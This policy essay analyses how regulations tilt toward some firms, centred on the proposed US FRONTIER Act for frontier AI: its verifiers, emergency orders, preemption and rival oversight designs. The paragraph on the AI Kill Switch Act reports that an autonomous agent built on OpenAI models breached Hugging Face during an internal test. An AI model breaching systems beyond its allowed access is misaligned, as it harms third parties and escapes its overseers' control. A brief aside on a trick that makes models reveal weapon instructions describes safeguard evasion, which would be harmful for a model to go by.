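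In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, co-sponsor Scott Franklin says the bill focuses only on "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models. This fairly describes the verifier duty, but a small company that trains one model above 10^26 operations would still face fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to report an incident, whereas California's fines apply only to large developers.

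A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. Therefore, only Congress could extend the law to efficient developers whose models fall below the compute threshold. The bill requires the official to consider advances in efficiency, even though these are a reason to lower the compute threshold, which the official cannot do.

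The financial tests include affiliates, but the definition of an affiliate appears to contain a drafting error. It covers companies linked "through an intermediary", so, read literally, it might exclude a subsidiary that its parent owns directly.

### How verification would work

A large developer has a yearly auditor, who checks whether the company followed its own safety framework. A very large developer needs both an auditor and a licensed verifier, who also judges whether the framework is good enough.

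An organisation applying for a verifier's licence must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan with the benchmarks and methods it would use. The Under Secretary approves the plan and sets minimum requirements through notice and comment. Private verifiers would therefore write most of the tests, within federal limits. This would let them adopt new methods quickly, but two developers with similar models could face tests of different difficulty.

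The verifier sends each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot negotiate over the findings before the government sees them. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will do about any problems, and the verifier then has a week to judge whether the response is adequate. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

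Under one proposed standard, a developer passes if its precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose two models each carry an expected harm of $2 billion, and one is expected to bring $10 billion in benefits and the other $1 billion. Only the first passes, although both are equally dangerous. The standard therefore favours models with many users and rewards developers for optimistic forecasts. A limit on risk alone would treat the two models alike, but it might block a model that did far more good than harm.

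Each developer chooses and pays its own verifier, which gives the verifier a reason to be lenient. But a verifier loses its licence if a developer's precautions turn out to be inadequate, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. This discourages leniency, though it may lead verifiers to recommend too many corrections to protect their licences. The bill forbids large developers to make an auditor's pay depend on the result, but it has no such ban for verifiers. It leaves verifiers' conflicts of interest to later regulations and does not stop a developer from changing verifiers after a critical report.

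Victims of a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct. This partial immunity makes it cheaper for a small organisation to become a verifier, since it needs less insurance, but removes one reason for verifiers to be careful.

### Who could stop a model

The bill bars a large developer from building or running a frontier model without a current registration. This differs from a licence because the Under Secretary has no grounds under the bill for rejecting a complete registration from a developer that has paid. The verifier cannot block a release either, but it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if it finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

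The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model, whatever the developer's tier. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and show adequate evidence for the order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it by making a new finding. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington and then appeal. Courts can review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds or if a final order follows.

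A mistaken order to suspend a model would hurt some developers much more than others. If the model is a company's only product, 45 days without sales would cost it about 12% of a year's revenue. A technology group that earns 2% of its revenue from the model would lose about 0.25%. The risk of a catastrophe justifies suspending a model before a full hearing, whatever the developer's size, but it less clearly justifies barring court review for six weeks. A quick review by a judge would help one-product companies most.

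### The queue for verifiers

Verification also depends on having enough people who can do it. Suppose Congress required approval before release, three verifiers each completed four assessments a year, and developers submitted 20 models in the first year. The verifiers would finish 12 that year, leaving a backlog of eight that would take eight months to clear. If developers submitted another 20 the next year, the backlog would grow to 16 models, or 16 months of work.

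A start-up with $60 million in the bank, costs of $10 million a month and no other product to sell would run out of money after six months of waiting for approval. An established developer could keep selling its previous model. It might gain from the delay, because its customers would have fewer new products to switch to. Owners of old power plants gained in a similar way when new ones became harder to build.

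The FRONTIER Act avoids most of this problem because developers do not have to wait for an assessment before a release, and the top tier exempts small firms. Verifier capacity would still matter within that tier. Each very large developer needs at least two reports a year, so the same three verifiers could serve six developers but would have no time left for the extra assessments that the Under Secretary may order.

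The starting date makes this worse, because the duty to hire a verifier begins one year after the Under Secretary first licenses a verifier with room for a client. A single opening would therefore start that year for every very large developer. Developers that booked early would be safe, but any that failed to find a verifier could face fines of up to $1 million a day. Congress could fix this by excusing developers that can prove no verifier had room.

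The shortage might affect smaller developers indirectly. The auditors who review middle-tier developers each year do not need a licence, but they do need technical expertise in frontier model safety. Few people have it, and very large developers could outbid everyone else for them.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the number of verifiers, their capacity, barriers to entry and their independence from the industry. Few of the other rules discussed here came with a regular official study of the market they created. The first GAO report would be due within a year of enactment, before any developer has to hire a verifier, so only later reports could show whether a queue for verifiers had formed.

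Developers would pay their auditors and verifiers directly. Developers' registration fees would cover only the cost of registration, so taxpayers would presumably fund the emergency orders and the licensing of verifiers. Like New York's law, the bill does not specify how to divide the fees among developers.

### Preempting state law

Federal preemption means that a national law displaces state laws on the same subject. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the clause is aimed at, although the word "new" might suggest that existing laws would survive.

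The ban on state rules is wider than the federal duties that would replace those rules, because it protects developers of any AI model, including models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. A company that trained a dangerous model with 8 × 10^25 operations would have no duties under the federal law, and no state could require it to disclose its catastrophic-risk tests. This favours efficient developers. Congress could still set a national standard if it limited preemption to the companies that the federal law covers.

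The bill sets no separate start date for preemption, so it would apparently apply from enactment, at least a year before the federal duty to publish a safety framework begins. Until then, large developers that now have to follow a published framework in California would have no equivalent duty anywhere in the country.

Industry groups argue that one set of rules would help small firms most. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports this view from Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, who said that conflicting state requirements could lead some services to withdraw from states where compliance becomes too difficult. This is plausible for broad laws on how businesses use AI, but it is a weak argument for preempting state laws on frontier developers, which already exclude nearly all small firms.

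The chief economist of CCIA, a tech trade group, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general, with no separate figure for frontier rules.

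### The bill in December 2026

The bill went to the House energy and commerce committee and the House science committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), Obernolte hoped in September for a November hearing and thought a combined AI package could be ready for a floor vote in December.

On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would change the bill's preemption provision to set a federal minimum, so that states could keep more protective laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that by 1 December she was considering going ahead without her fellow sponsor Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes. Her version would also expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help to build new models. She had not yet released its text.

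A bill that does not pass before a Congress ends must be reintroduced in the next one. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but President Trump can still veto their bills. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) therefore calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

A floor would let states cover the efficient developers that the federal thresholds miss. It would also leave national companies with several sets of rules, and someone would have to decide which state laws count as more protective. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises this question. If a state law required faster incident reports but fewer audits, for example, a court would have to weigh one against the other.

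### Other ways to organise the review

Other proposals assign the work to different bodies. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, has a plan for the government to do the review itself. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-funded standards body. Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits from 2028. In California, AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors. SB 813, also in California, would, as introduced in 2025, let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and give certified developers some legal protection. The table gives the usual arrangement for each design, since details such as fees and appeals depend on the final wording.

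| Design | Who pays | Who writes the tests | Who may refuse | Who can appeal, and where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed verifiers (FRONTIER Act) | Developers pay the verifiers | Verifiers, with federal approval | Nobody before release; the Commerce Secretary in an emergency | The developer, at a Commerce hearing and then in federal court |
| Government review (Gottheimer) | Taxpayers, unless the law sets a fee | Officials | The agency, if release needs approval | The developer, in court |
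| Industry-funded body (Hassabis) | Member companies | The body's experts | The body, if its approval is compulsory | The developer, to the body or a public regulator above it |
| Required audits (SB 315) | Developers | Auditors, within state rules | Nobody before release | The developer, in court if the state takes action |
| Auditor register (AB 1405) | Developers pay for the audits | Other laws or the auditors | The state may exclude an auditor | The auditor |
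| Voluntary certification (SB 813) | Developers that want a certificate | The certifying bodies | The body may refuse a certificate, but not a release | The developer, to the body or the state |

Government review prevents developers from choosing their own inspectors. It also makes them all wait on a single office, which might have to compete with them for staff. If Congress underfunded that office, every developer would face delays, and those with older products to sell would again suffer least.

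An industry-funded body could pay competitive salaries, but it would depend on the companies it judged. American securities brokers fund a similar private body, FINRA, which writes rules and disciplines its members. A federal agency supervises FINRA and hears brokers' appeals. FINRA has thousands of members, so few provide a large share of its budget. A body for frontier AI might have six, and if one supplied 40% of the money and threatened to leave, the body would be under pressure to give in. New companies would also have to pass tests that their established competitors had helped to write. Public supervision, open membership and compulsory fees based on revenue would reduce these risks.

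The two California bills might survive the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause, which bars only new obligations on developers. AB 1405 places its duties on auditors, and SB 813's certificates are voluntary. Certification can still become a requirement in practice if insurers or large customers insist on it. A start-up would then have to pay for a certificate that no law required, but it could also use the certificate to show that it was as safe as a famous competitor.

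The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow down or shut down a system. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But the bill covers only systems offered to outsiders and excludes incidents in structured tests. The breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it. The FRONTIER Act does cover internal use. It would also be the only federal means of restricting a model over an imminent catastrophic risk, so Congress would have to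 reconcile the two bills before passing both.

### Whether OpenAI and Anthropic want rules that protect them

In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear in order to capture regulators. Critics had made a similar charge against OpenAI since Altman's call for licences. The argument has four steps:

1. Safety rules impose costs that are largely fixed.
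2. OpenAI and Anthropic can bear those costs more easily than smaller competitors.
3. Both companies have warned of great dangers and asked for rules.
4. They therefore want the rules because these will hold back competitors.

Audits and safety frameworks have large fixed costs, but whether small competitors would bear them depends on the rule. A licence for every capable model, like the one Altman described in 2023, could have put start-ups in the queue described above. The FRONTIER Act places its heaviest duties on companies with over $5 billion in revenue, which almost certainly include OpenAI and Anthropic, and it places none on a start-up below 10^26 operations. Large companies therefore could not use these duties to raise the costs of exempt start-ups.

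If verification costs $20 million a year (an invented figure), that is 1.2% of revenue for a developer that has just reached the top tier and 0.005% for a technology group with revenue of $400 billion. Within the top tier, the fixed cost therefore favours much larger groups like Google over OpenAI and Anthropic.

The companies' requests have also been less consistent than the charge implies. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, and in May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, but that law largely made compulsory what leading developers already did, so the endorsement is weak evidence of either sincerity or self-interest.

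The final step does not follow even if the others hold. As with Stigler's truck limits, a company can benefit from a rule it would have wanted anyway. In Yandle's story the Baptists and the bootleggers were different people, but one laboratory can be both, with staff who sincerely fear a catastrophe and investors who would welcome fewer competitors. A laboratory's commercial interest is no reason to reject a rule against a real danger, but even a sincere laboratory can ask for a rule that shuts out competitors for no good reason.

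Examining individual clauses is more useful than arguing about motives in general. Saxena reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said both large developers and safety advocates support disclosure and outside audits. This agreement doesn't show whether developers are motivated by safety or commercial advantage, since they could support these measures for either reason. The bill's supporters also include Fathom, a nonprofit that developed the independent verification model and takes no money from corporations.

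The companies' positions on preemption would be better evidence of their motives than any warning about the technology. Blocking stricter state laws saves large developers money and adds nothing to safety unless the federal rules are stronger. A laboratory would be giving up an advantage, and so showing good faith, if it accepted a federal minimum that states could exceed or asked for public funding to help smaller developers pay for audits.

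### Antitrust exemptions for safety work

A related dispute is over what laboratories may agree among themselves. American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so lawyers may advise against a joint promise to delay dangerous models, even if every company would prefer to wait and fears only that the others won't. Proposed antitrust exemptions would let laboratories coordinate on safety without this legal risk, but the FRONTIER Act does not include one.

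An antitrust exemption is easiest to justify when it covers information sharing. If one laboratory finds that a certain trick makes models reveal how to build a weapon, its competitors should hear about it quickly, and telling them does not raise prices. Congress took this approach in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protected companies that exchanged information about cyber threats but still prohibited price-fixing.

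Agreements to delay releases are harder to justify. Suppose three laboratories with 90% of the market agree not to release a new model until it passes a shared test. The public gains if the test catches a real danger, but if the test is needlessly slow, the three keep selling their old models at the old prices, as a cartel would. A fourth laboratory outside the agreement might win their customers, which gives the three a reason to ask the government to make the test compulsory.

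A public regulator could reduce this risk by approving each agreement for a limited time, publishing the test and letting any developer join on the same terms. It could also require the developers to show why they have to delay together. A developer that thinks its own model is too dangerous can already hold it back without an exemption, so an agreement would be justified only if the danger would persist when one developer waited and the others didn't.

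## Types of structural bias across the cases

A French works council and an AI safety audit have little in common, but both become compulsory when a firm passes a certain size. Sorting tilts by the feature of the rule that produces them makes such different rules comparable. Six features account for nearly all the tilts described so far:

- A fixed cost takes a larger share of revenue from a small firm than from a large one.
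- A cut-off makes duties begin at a set value of some measure, so a party just below it fares better than an almost identical party just above.
- A date of entry puts heavier duties on whoever arrives after it.
- Control of approval lets an official or private body decide what may be sold, which favours parties that can satisfy that body or afford to wait for it.
- Unequal participation means that some parties can supply more of the evidence from which officials write a rule.
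- A poor proxy stands in for a risk but tracks it less well for some parties than for others.

| Type | Rule | Who gained | Who lost | How long | Did the purpose require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost | GDPR liability for web vendors | Google, relative to its competitors | Small vendors | About six months overall, longer in advertising | Less data sharing, yes; distrust of unknown vendors, no |
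| Fixed cost | Evidence for each e-cigarette | Firms with a few best-sellers | Shops with many minor flavours | Since 2020 | Testing, yes; separate studies of similar liquids, probably not |
| Cut-off | French duties from 50 employees | Small firms, and larger ones that under-reported their staff | Workers, and large firms that complied | Decades, with a mild distortion still visible in 2022 | Lighter procedures, yes; lower wages, no |
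| Date of entry | New Source Review | Owners of old coal plants | Builders of new plants; people breathing the extra pollution | More than 30 years | For a transition, yes; for decades, no |
| Date of entry | Certification of new cement plants | Established cement makers | Newcomers and cement buyers | Since 1990 | Yes, unless a cheaper assessment would do |
| Date of entry | Exemption for tobacco products on sale in February 2007 | Existing cigarettes | Newer products, including e-cigarettes | Since 2009 | Keeping cigarettes legal, arguably; testing only newer products, hard to justify |
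| Control of approval | FDA review of e-cigarettes | Licence holders, where the FDA enforces the rule | Law-abiding firms that the FDA refused | Since 2020 | Strict review, yes; unclear standards of evidence, no |
| Control of approval | Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Groups with many products | Developers with one product | Not in force | Speed, yes; six weeks without full court review, less clearly |
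| Unequal participation | Public comment on obscure rules | Businesses | Groups with little money | As long as participation stays unequal | No |
| Poor proxy | Compute threshold in California and New York | Developers that need less compute | Equally capable developers that need more | Since January 2026 in California | No, though a better measure is hard to find |
| Poor proxy | Revenue test in the same two laws | Well-funded laboratories with little revenue | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Until the laboratory's revenue grows | No |

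The type of bias gives a fair idea of who will gain. Fixed costs and unequal participation favour parties with money, which are usually large, while size cut-offs favour small firms. Rules based on date of entry favour earlier entrants, so an old coal plant gains whether a national utility or a small town owns it. A poor proxy can favour any kind of party, because it benefits whichever ones the measure misses.

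The beneficiaries of approval rules are the hardest to predict. R.J. Reynolds, for example, opposed the tobacco law but came to lead in e-cigarette authorisations. The table can't show how common each type of bias is, because researchers tend to study rules where they expect to find an effect.

### Overlaps and justified tilts

The e-cigarette rules take up three rows, and the relevant row depends on which parties are being compared. Suppose Congress abolished the 2007 date, so that every cigarette needed a full application too. Old cigarettes would lose their advantage over e-cigarettes, but the change would not help a shop with 100 liquids compete with a best-selling pod, because the shop would still have to pay for evidence on far more products. If the government instead paid for all the studies, the shop would catch up with the pod on cost, but old cigarettes would still need no approval.

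The compute thresholds combine a cut-off with a poor proxy. Raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP would change which developers it covers, but an efficient developer could still escape duties that bind an equally capable competitor. A test of dangerous abilities would fix that, but a model that scored just below the cut-off would still be exempt.

Lawmakers often create one type of bias while correcting another. If they exempt small firms from a fixed cost, they introduce a cut-off and have to choose whether to measure size by staff, revenue or compute.

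A tilt towards one party can fit one of the six types and still be justified. The weight limit on a weak bridge is a cut-off that favours couriers with vans, but it needs no correction. The FRONTIER Act also favours start-ups by tying coverage to AI research spending. In the statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, co-sponsor Scott Franklin defends this approach because it "avoids one-size-fits-all mandates". The tilt is justified because a company that has spent $5 million is unlikely to have built one of the most dangerous models.

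### Does regulation generally favour large firms?

A firm faces many rules at once, some with exemptions for small firms and some without, so studies of single rules cannot measure their combined burden. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) uses the tasks employees do at work to estimate it.

They started with O*NET, a public database that breaks American occupations down into 19,636 tasks. They used keywords, their own judgement and language software to assess how closely each task relates to regulation. They then scored each occupation, giving more weight to its more important tasks. Finally, they applied the scores to a government survey of about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014, which shows how much each employer spends on each occupation.

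Suppose a clinic pays $2 million a year in wages. Its compliance officer earns $60,000 and has a score of 50%, its nurses earn $500,000 between them and have a score of 2%, and everyone else scores zero. Compliance then costs the clinic $30,000 for the officer's time and $10,000 for the nurses', or 2% of its wage bill. The actual average was 1.34% on the narrowest definition of regulatory work and 3.33% on a broad one that includes tax.

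In the published version of Trebbi and Zhang's *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, the share of the wage bill spent on compliance was highest in firms with about 500 employees. It was about 47% higher there than in the smallest firms and 18% higher than in the largest. These figures imply that the share was about a quarter higher in the largest firms than in the smallest. The working paper's abstract gives about 40% for both gaps.

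Exemptions and fixed costs can together produce this hump. Suppose a duty begins at 50 employees and costs $100,000 a year, and every employee earns $50,000. A firm of 49 pays nothing. A firm of 50 pays 4% of its wage bill, a firm of 500 pays 0.4%, and a firm of 5,000 pays 0.04%. One rule causes a sudden jump and then a long decline. But real firms face many rules with different cut-offs, so a growing firm keeps meeting new duties while the cost of the old ones shrinks relative to its wages. Once it has passed most of the cut-offs, the total cost falls relative to its wages.

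The data fit the second half of this explanation well. Large firms give more of their compliance work to specialists, who can presumably do it faster. The share of compliance spending that goes to specialists is almost three times as high in firms with 5,000 employees as in firms with 50.

The burden on small firms could instead be low because inspectors rarely visit them and they don't bother to comply. To test this, Trebbi and colleagues identified the tasks firms spent more on when federal agencies added rules, and the tasks they spent more on when agencies hired more regulatory staff. Tasks linked to rules accounted for 97% of the gap between the smallest firms and those with about 500 employees. Spending on tasks linked to enforcement hardly varied with firm size.

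This is decent evidence for exemptions, though weaker than the 97% figure makes it look. A small firm that expects no inspection probably also spends less on learning the rules, and the method would count this lower spending as an effect of the rules. Weak checking clearly mattered at the French threshold, where employers avoided duties by declaring 49 staff.

The hump also appears in 14 million job advertisements. When hiring for the same occupation, mid-sized firms asked for more regulatory skills than small or large firms did, and this demand peaked at around 800 employees. The hump remains when the cost of equipment is added, but it is less pronounced in manufacturing and utilities.

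The measure probably understates the burden on small firms. It leaves out payments to outside lawyers and accountants. In surveys, these payments make up only 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing, but a firm with five employees is more likely than a bank to send its paperwork to an accountant. The measure also does not separate the one-time cost of setting up a compliance system, and it misses businesses that nobody started. A cement maker that gives up on a new plant because certification is too expensive has no compliance staff there to count. Trebbi and colleagues also did not try to measure the benefits of regulation.

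Among firms already in business, American regulation seems to weigh most on mid-sized ones. *Politicians claim regulation hurts small businesses* (Trebbi, Simkovic and Zhang, 2024) reports that the share of wages spent on compliance rises and then falls as companies grow, and the rise may deter some from growing. Large firms may benefit from this pattern, even though they spend a larger share of wages on compliance than the smallest firms do, because a competitor with 500 employees is usually a greater threat to them than one with five.

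### Whether anyone intended the tilt

Large firms that gain from a rule may have asked for it. *Lobbying for Regulations* (Macedoni and Weinberger, 2026) examines which American firms lobbied for stricter rules. In their model, a new rule raises every firm's costs, but the least productive firms close and the survivors take over their customers. A large firm can gain more from the closures than it pays to comply, provided the rule raises fixed costs.

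No firm in the model has reason to lobby for a rule that only raises the cost of each unit. But in Salop and Scheffman's model, a dominant firm can profit from such a cost increase.

Macedoni and Weinberger's evidence comes from reports that American lobbyists have to file, covering 1999 to 2020. The reports describe the subject of the lobbying but often leave the client's position unclear. For example, a company listed as supporting a resolution may be opposing regulation, because the resolution would strike down an environmental rule. The researchers classified a sample by hand as supporting stricter regulation, opposing it, or unclear, and trained software to classify the rest.

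Macedoni and Weinberger found that, among firms with the same amount of capital, one at the 75th percentile of sales was 12 percentage points more likely to support strict rules than one at the 25th. The link was strongest in concentrated industries, where the remaining firms gain more when a competitor leaves. Firms with heavy debts or specialised equipment tended to oppose regulation. A chemical company may have to rebuild a plant to meet a new standard, while a company whose main asset is intellectual property can adapt more easily.

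The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. In Macedoni and Weinberger's 2024 version of the study, a doubling of sales was associated with a rise of only about 0.1 percentage points in the probability of support. The software classed about 97% of the reports with a clear position as supportive, compared with 79% of those the researchers read themselves. The two samples covered different subjects, but the software may well have missed many opponents. Klement's *Companies don’t always oppose regulation* puts the supportive share at about two-thirds. The average company in the 2024 data had yearly sales of $19 billion, so the study's "smaller" firms were not small in the ordinary sense.

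A company's support for a rule does not show why the company supports it. ExxonMobil backed stricter rules in every lobbying report where the researchers could determine its position, and it has publicly supported a federal rule on methane. It may expect smaller producers to struggle with the cost, want a better reputation, or already own the equipment it would need, and its lobbying reports could look the same in each case.

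Macedoni and Weinberger tested some other explanations. A large firm might support a rule to influence the wording, advertise its quality or improve its public image. The link between size and support remained after they accounted for these motives using data on lobbying budgets, research spending and social responsibility ratings. But these measures are rough, and none identifies a firm that already meets the proposed standard. The researchers also found that more heavily regulated industries lost more small firms, but acknowledged that this does not prove regulation caused the exits.

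Lawmakers may not intend the bias in a rule. Garicano and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone meant French labour law to lower wages, and the senators who exempted old coal plants in 1977 expected most of them to close. It is much harder to find an innocent explanation for Texas's payload limits, which were different for trucks that served one railway station and trucks that served two. A clause with no plausible public purpose is better evidence of intent than a company's support for the whole law.

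Intent matters most when choosing a remedy. Legislators may correct an accidental bias once someone points it out, but they will need more persuading if they intended it.

### How tilts change over time

The GDPR's effect on web vendors largely faded within six months, perhaps because sites stopped expecting fines. A bias that fades for this reason can return when enforcement resumes, as it did here.

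Other biases persist because each new party starts with the same disadvantage, even if earlier ones have outgrown it. For example, every company that wants to build a cement plant must get it certified, however long the established plants have been running.

A rule that exempts parties who entered before a certain date can become more biased over time, because lawmakers often tighten the standard for newcomers without changing the exemption. Market growth can have a similar effect, as it probably did for truckers who already held federal licences.

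An unchanged rule can also favour a party at first and work against it later. Slow rule-making procedures, for example, help AI companies only until strict rules are in place. The 2007 date in tobacco law protected Philip Morris's cigarettes but later required its parent company to seek approval for e-cigarettes.

Threshold drift may shift the benefit of staying below a compute threshold from small developers in general to efficient developers of any size. Whenever a rule uses a fixed number in a fast-moving market, its early effects are a poor guide to its later ones.

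### How a rule creates its own defenders

Some structural biases last because the parties that gain from them defend them. Pierson's *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993) reviewed research on policy feedback, in which an existing policy changes the politics of later decisions. A policy can create "spoils" that give its beneficiaries a motive to organise, and it can also give them the means, such as money, members or access to officials.

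After the US Congress made pensions for Civil War veterans more generous, the veterans organised to demand even better ones. In Sweden, the government let trade unions run the unemployment insurance funds, which gave workers a strong reason to join a union. As the unions grew, they gained more political influence.

An exemption from regulation can work in the same way. Suppose a utility owns 20 old coal plants and the exemption adds $6.7 million a year to the profit of each, as in the example where the rule raised building costs by 50%. The exemption is then worth $134 million a year to the utility. If lobbying reduces the chance of repeal by five percentage points, it is worth up to $6.7 million for each year at stake, and the utility can pay for it out of the profits from the exemption. Companies that might have built cleaner plants have no such income, and some were never founded.

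In *Political Power and Market Power*, Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2024) combined data on American mergers, lobbying and campaign contributions from 1999 to 2017 and found that lobbying rose after firms merged. Gaining market power through a merger is different from gaining it through a favourable rule, but the result fits the idea that companies use a stronger market position to seek political influence.

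Governments can also come to depend on the parties involved in a policy. Pierson notes that when a policy needs information or skilled staff that only an outside group can supply, the group gains influence over what the government does next. The FRONTIER Act could create such a group by requiring every very large developer to retain a licensed verifier (summary by Rep. Trahan's office, 2026). Verifiers would earn their living from this requirement, and officials would rely on their expertise. The verifiers would have reason to oppose both repeal of the requirement and a cheaper form of oversight that needed fewer of them.

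Policy feedback can also strengthen a rule's opponents. Pierson cites David Vogel's account of American regulation in the early 1970s, when many new laws applied to companies across industries. Executives became more aware of their shared interests and formed or revived organisations such as the Business Roundtable to represent them. A rule that burdens one small industry is less likely to unite so many opponents.

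Pierson warned that examples like these show that feedback happens, but not how often or under what conditions. Even well-funded beneficiaries do not always win. The owners of old coal plants kept their exemption from New Source Review, but other federal rules eventually required those plants to control their pollution.

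## How to detect a tilt early

A structural bias is easiest to correct before any party depends on it, but at that stage nobody has seen its effects. Writers on technology policy call this the Collingridge dilemma. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) explains that a government can intervene early in a technology's life but cannot foresee the impact, and that change is difficult by the time the impact is clear. An analyst therefore has to forecast a rule's effects from the draft text, then check those forecasts against data once the rule is in force.

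### Checks on a draft

A simple table of who pays, who is exempt and who decides is a good start, with columns for the day the rule takes effect, two years later and five years later. Drafters have to write down their assumptions to fill in the later columns, such as the senators' belief in 1977 that most old coal plants would soon close.

Choosing which parties to list requires judgment. Carvão and colleagues built software that scores AI bills by how strongly they emphasise goals such as safety or competition, and they acknowledge that no method of policy analysis is value-free. A table for the French labour law that listed only large and small firms would have left out the workers, who lost the most.

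The next check is to compare compliance cost as a share of each party's revenue, F/R + v, where F is the fixed cost, R is revenue and v is the variable cost per dollar of revenue. The fixed cost should include earnings lost while waiting for approval. If a company expects a new product to earn $2 million a month, a four-month review costs it $8 million, even if the application fee is only $10,000.

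If the rule has a threshold, the analyst can estimate when each party will cross it. The formula for compute thresholds, t = ln(m) / ln(g), also works here, where m is the threshold divided by the party's present size and g is the party's yearly growth factor. A firm with 30 employees that grows by 20% a year reaches a threshold of 50 in 2.8 years, but at 10% a year it takes 5.4. Growth rates rarely stay constant, so it helps to calculate a fast and a slow case, just as Kumar and Manning's forecast of covered AI models gives ranges.

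The last check is to imagine the parties' positions swapped under the same rule and ask whether its defenders could still give the same reason for it. The weight limit on the weak bridge would make as much sense if the courier owned the heavy lorries and the haulier owned the vans. Texas's payload limits do badly on this test. If the railways had owned the trucks that served two stations, they would hardly have defended a lower limit for them, since those trucks did no more damage to the road.

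The reason people give matters, because anyone can claim that they would still support a rule. The test does not measure the size of a tilt, and a rule that passes can still burden a party more than its purpose requires.

### Official impact tests

Governments already require some of these checks. Under the US Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980, a federal agency must analyse how a proposed rule would affect small businesses, small local governments and small non-profit organisations, and describe alternatives that would burden them less. It does not have to choose the least burdensome one. It can also skip the analysis if the agency's head certifies that the rule will not have a "significant" impact on a "substantial" number of small entities, terms the Act does not define.

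According to GAO's *Regulatory Flexibility Act*, published in April 2025, agencies certified 142 (73%) of the 195 significant rules that the Act covered in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. Another 88 significant rules fell outside the Act because agencies issued them without first publishing a proposal.

Many of the certifications may be right. GAO examined 55 of them at four agencies. In 23, the agency concluded that the rule would not affect small entities, would have no economic impact, or would help them. In the other 32, the agency expected some effect, but not a significant one on a substantial number of small entities. One asbestos reporting rule, for example, affected 14 small businesses and cost 12 of them less than 1% of their revenue.

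The SBA Office of Advocacy (2026) takes a much harsher view. It reports that agencies certified or claimed exemptions for nearly two-thirds of all major rules, and it calls unlawful certifications widespread. Mulligan (2026) told Congress that the report covers thousands of final rules from the Biden administration. The office's job is to argue for small businesses within the US government, and GAO found that the certifications it reviewed generally met the Act's requirements. But GAO also found that in several of the supporting analyses, agencies did not state what they had counted as "significant" or "substantial", which makes their conclusions hard for an outsider to check.

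None of the full analyses that GAO reviewed considered indirect costs. Such an analysis would have missed much of the GDPR's effect on small web vendors, which lost business because their customers feared liability.

The Act sometimes changes a rule. The Federal Aviation Administration certified a proposal on airport safety systems but still asked small airports about their costs. After many of them objected, it did the full analysis and narrowed the final rule to cover fewer of them. One example does not show how often this happens, and the agency had asked for comments that its certification did not require.

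The EU has a similar test for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). An opinion published by the European Commission (2023) describes an "SME filter", in which a network of national SME envoys helps identify proposals that need closer study. BusinessEurope (2024), a business lobby, checked 23 of the Commission's impact assessments. Almost all considered whether the proposal affected SMEs, but officials did not apply the full test consistently.

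*Evidence Consultation and Simplicity Improving the Quality of EU Lawmaking* (2026), from the free-market think tank network EPICENTER, similarly finds that EU impact assessments are now standard but often limited in substance. It adds that the EU has applied its procedures unevenly when politicians were in a hurry. Both groups want lighter regulation, and their evidence concerns the quality of the assessments rather than how many laws changed because of them.

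These American and European tests look for harm to small organisations, so they can overlook rules that favour small firms at others' expense. The competition checklist of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, is broader. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Competition Assessment* (2009), which a newer version replaced in 2019, asks governments to look for rules that limit any of four things:

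- the number or range of suppliers
- what suppliers can do
- their incentives to compete
- consumers' choices and information

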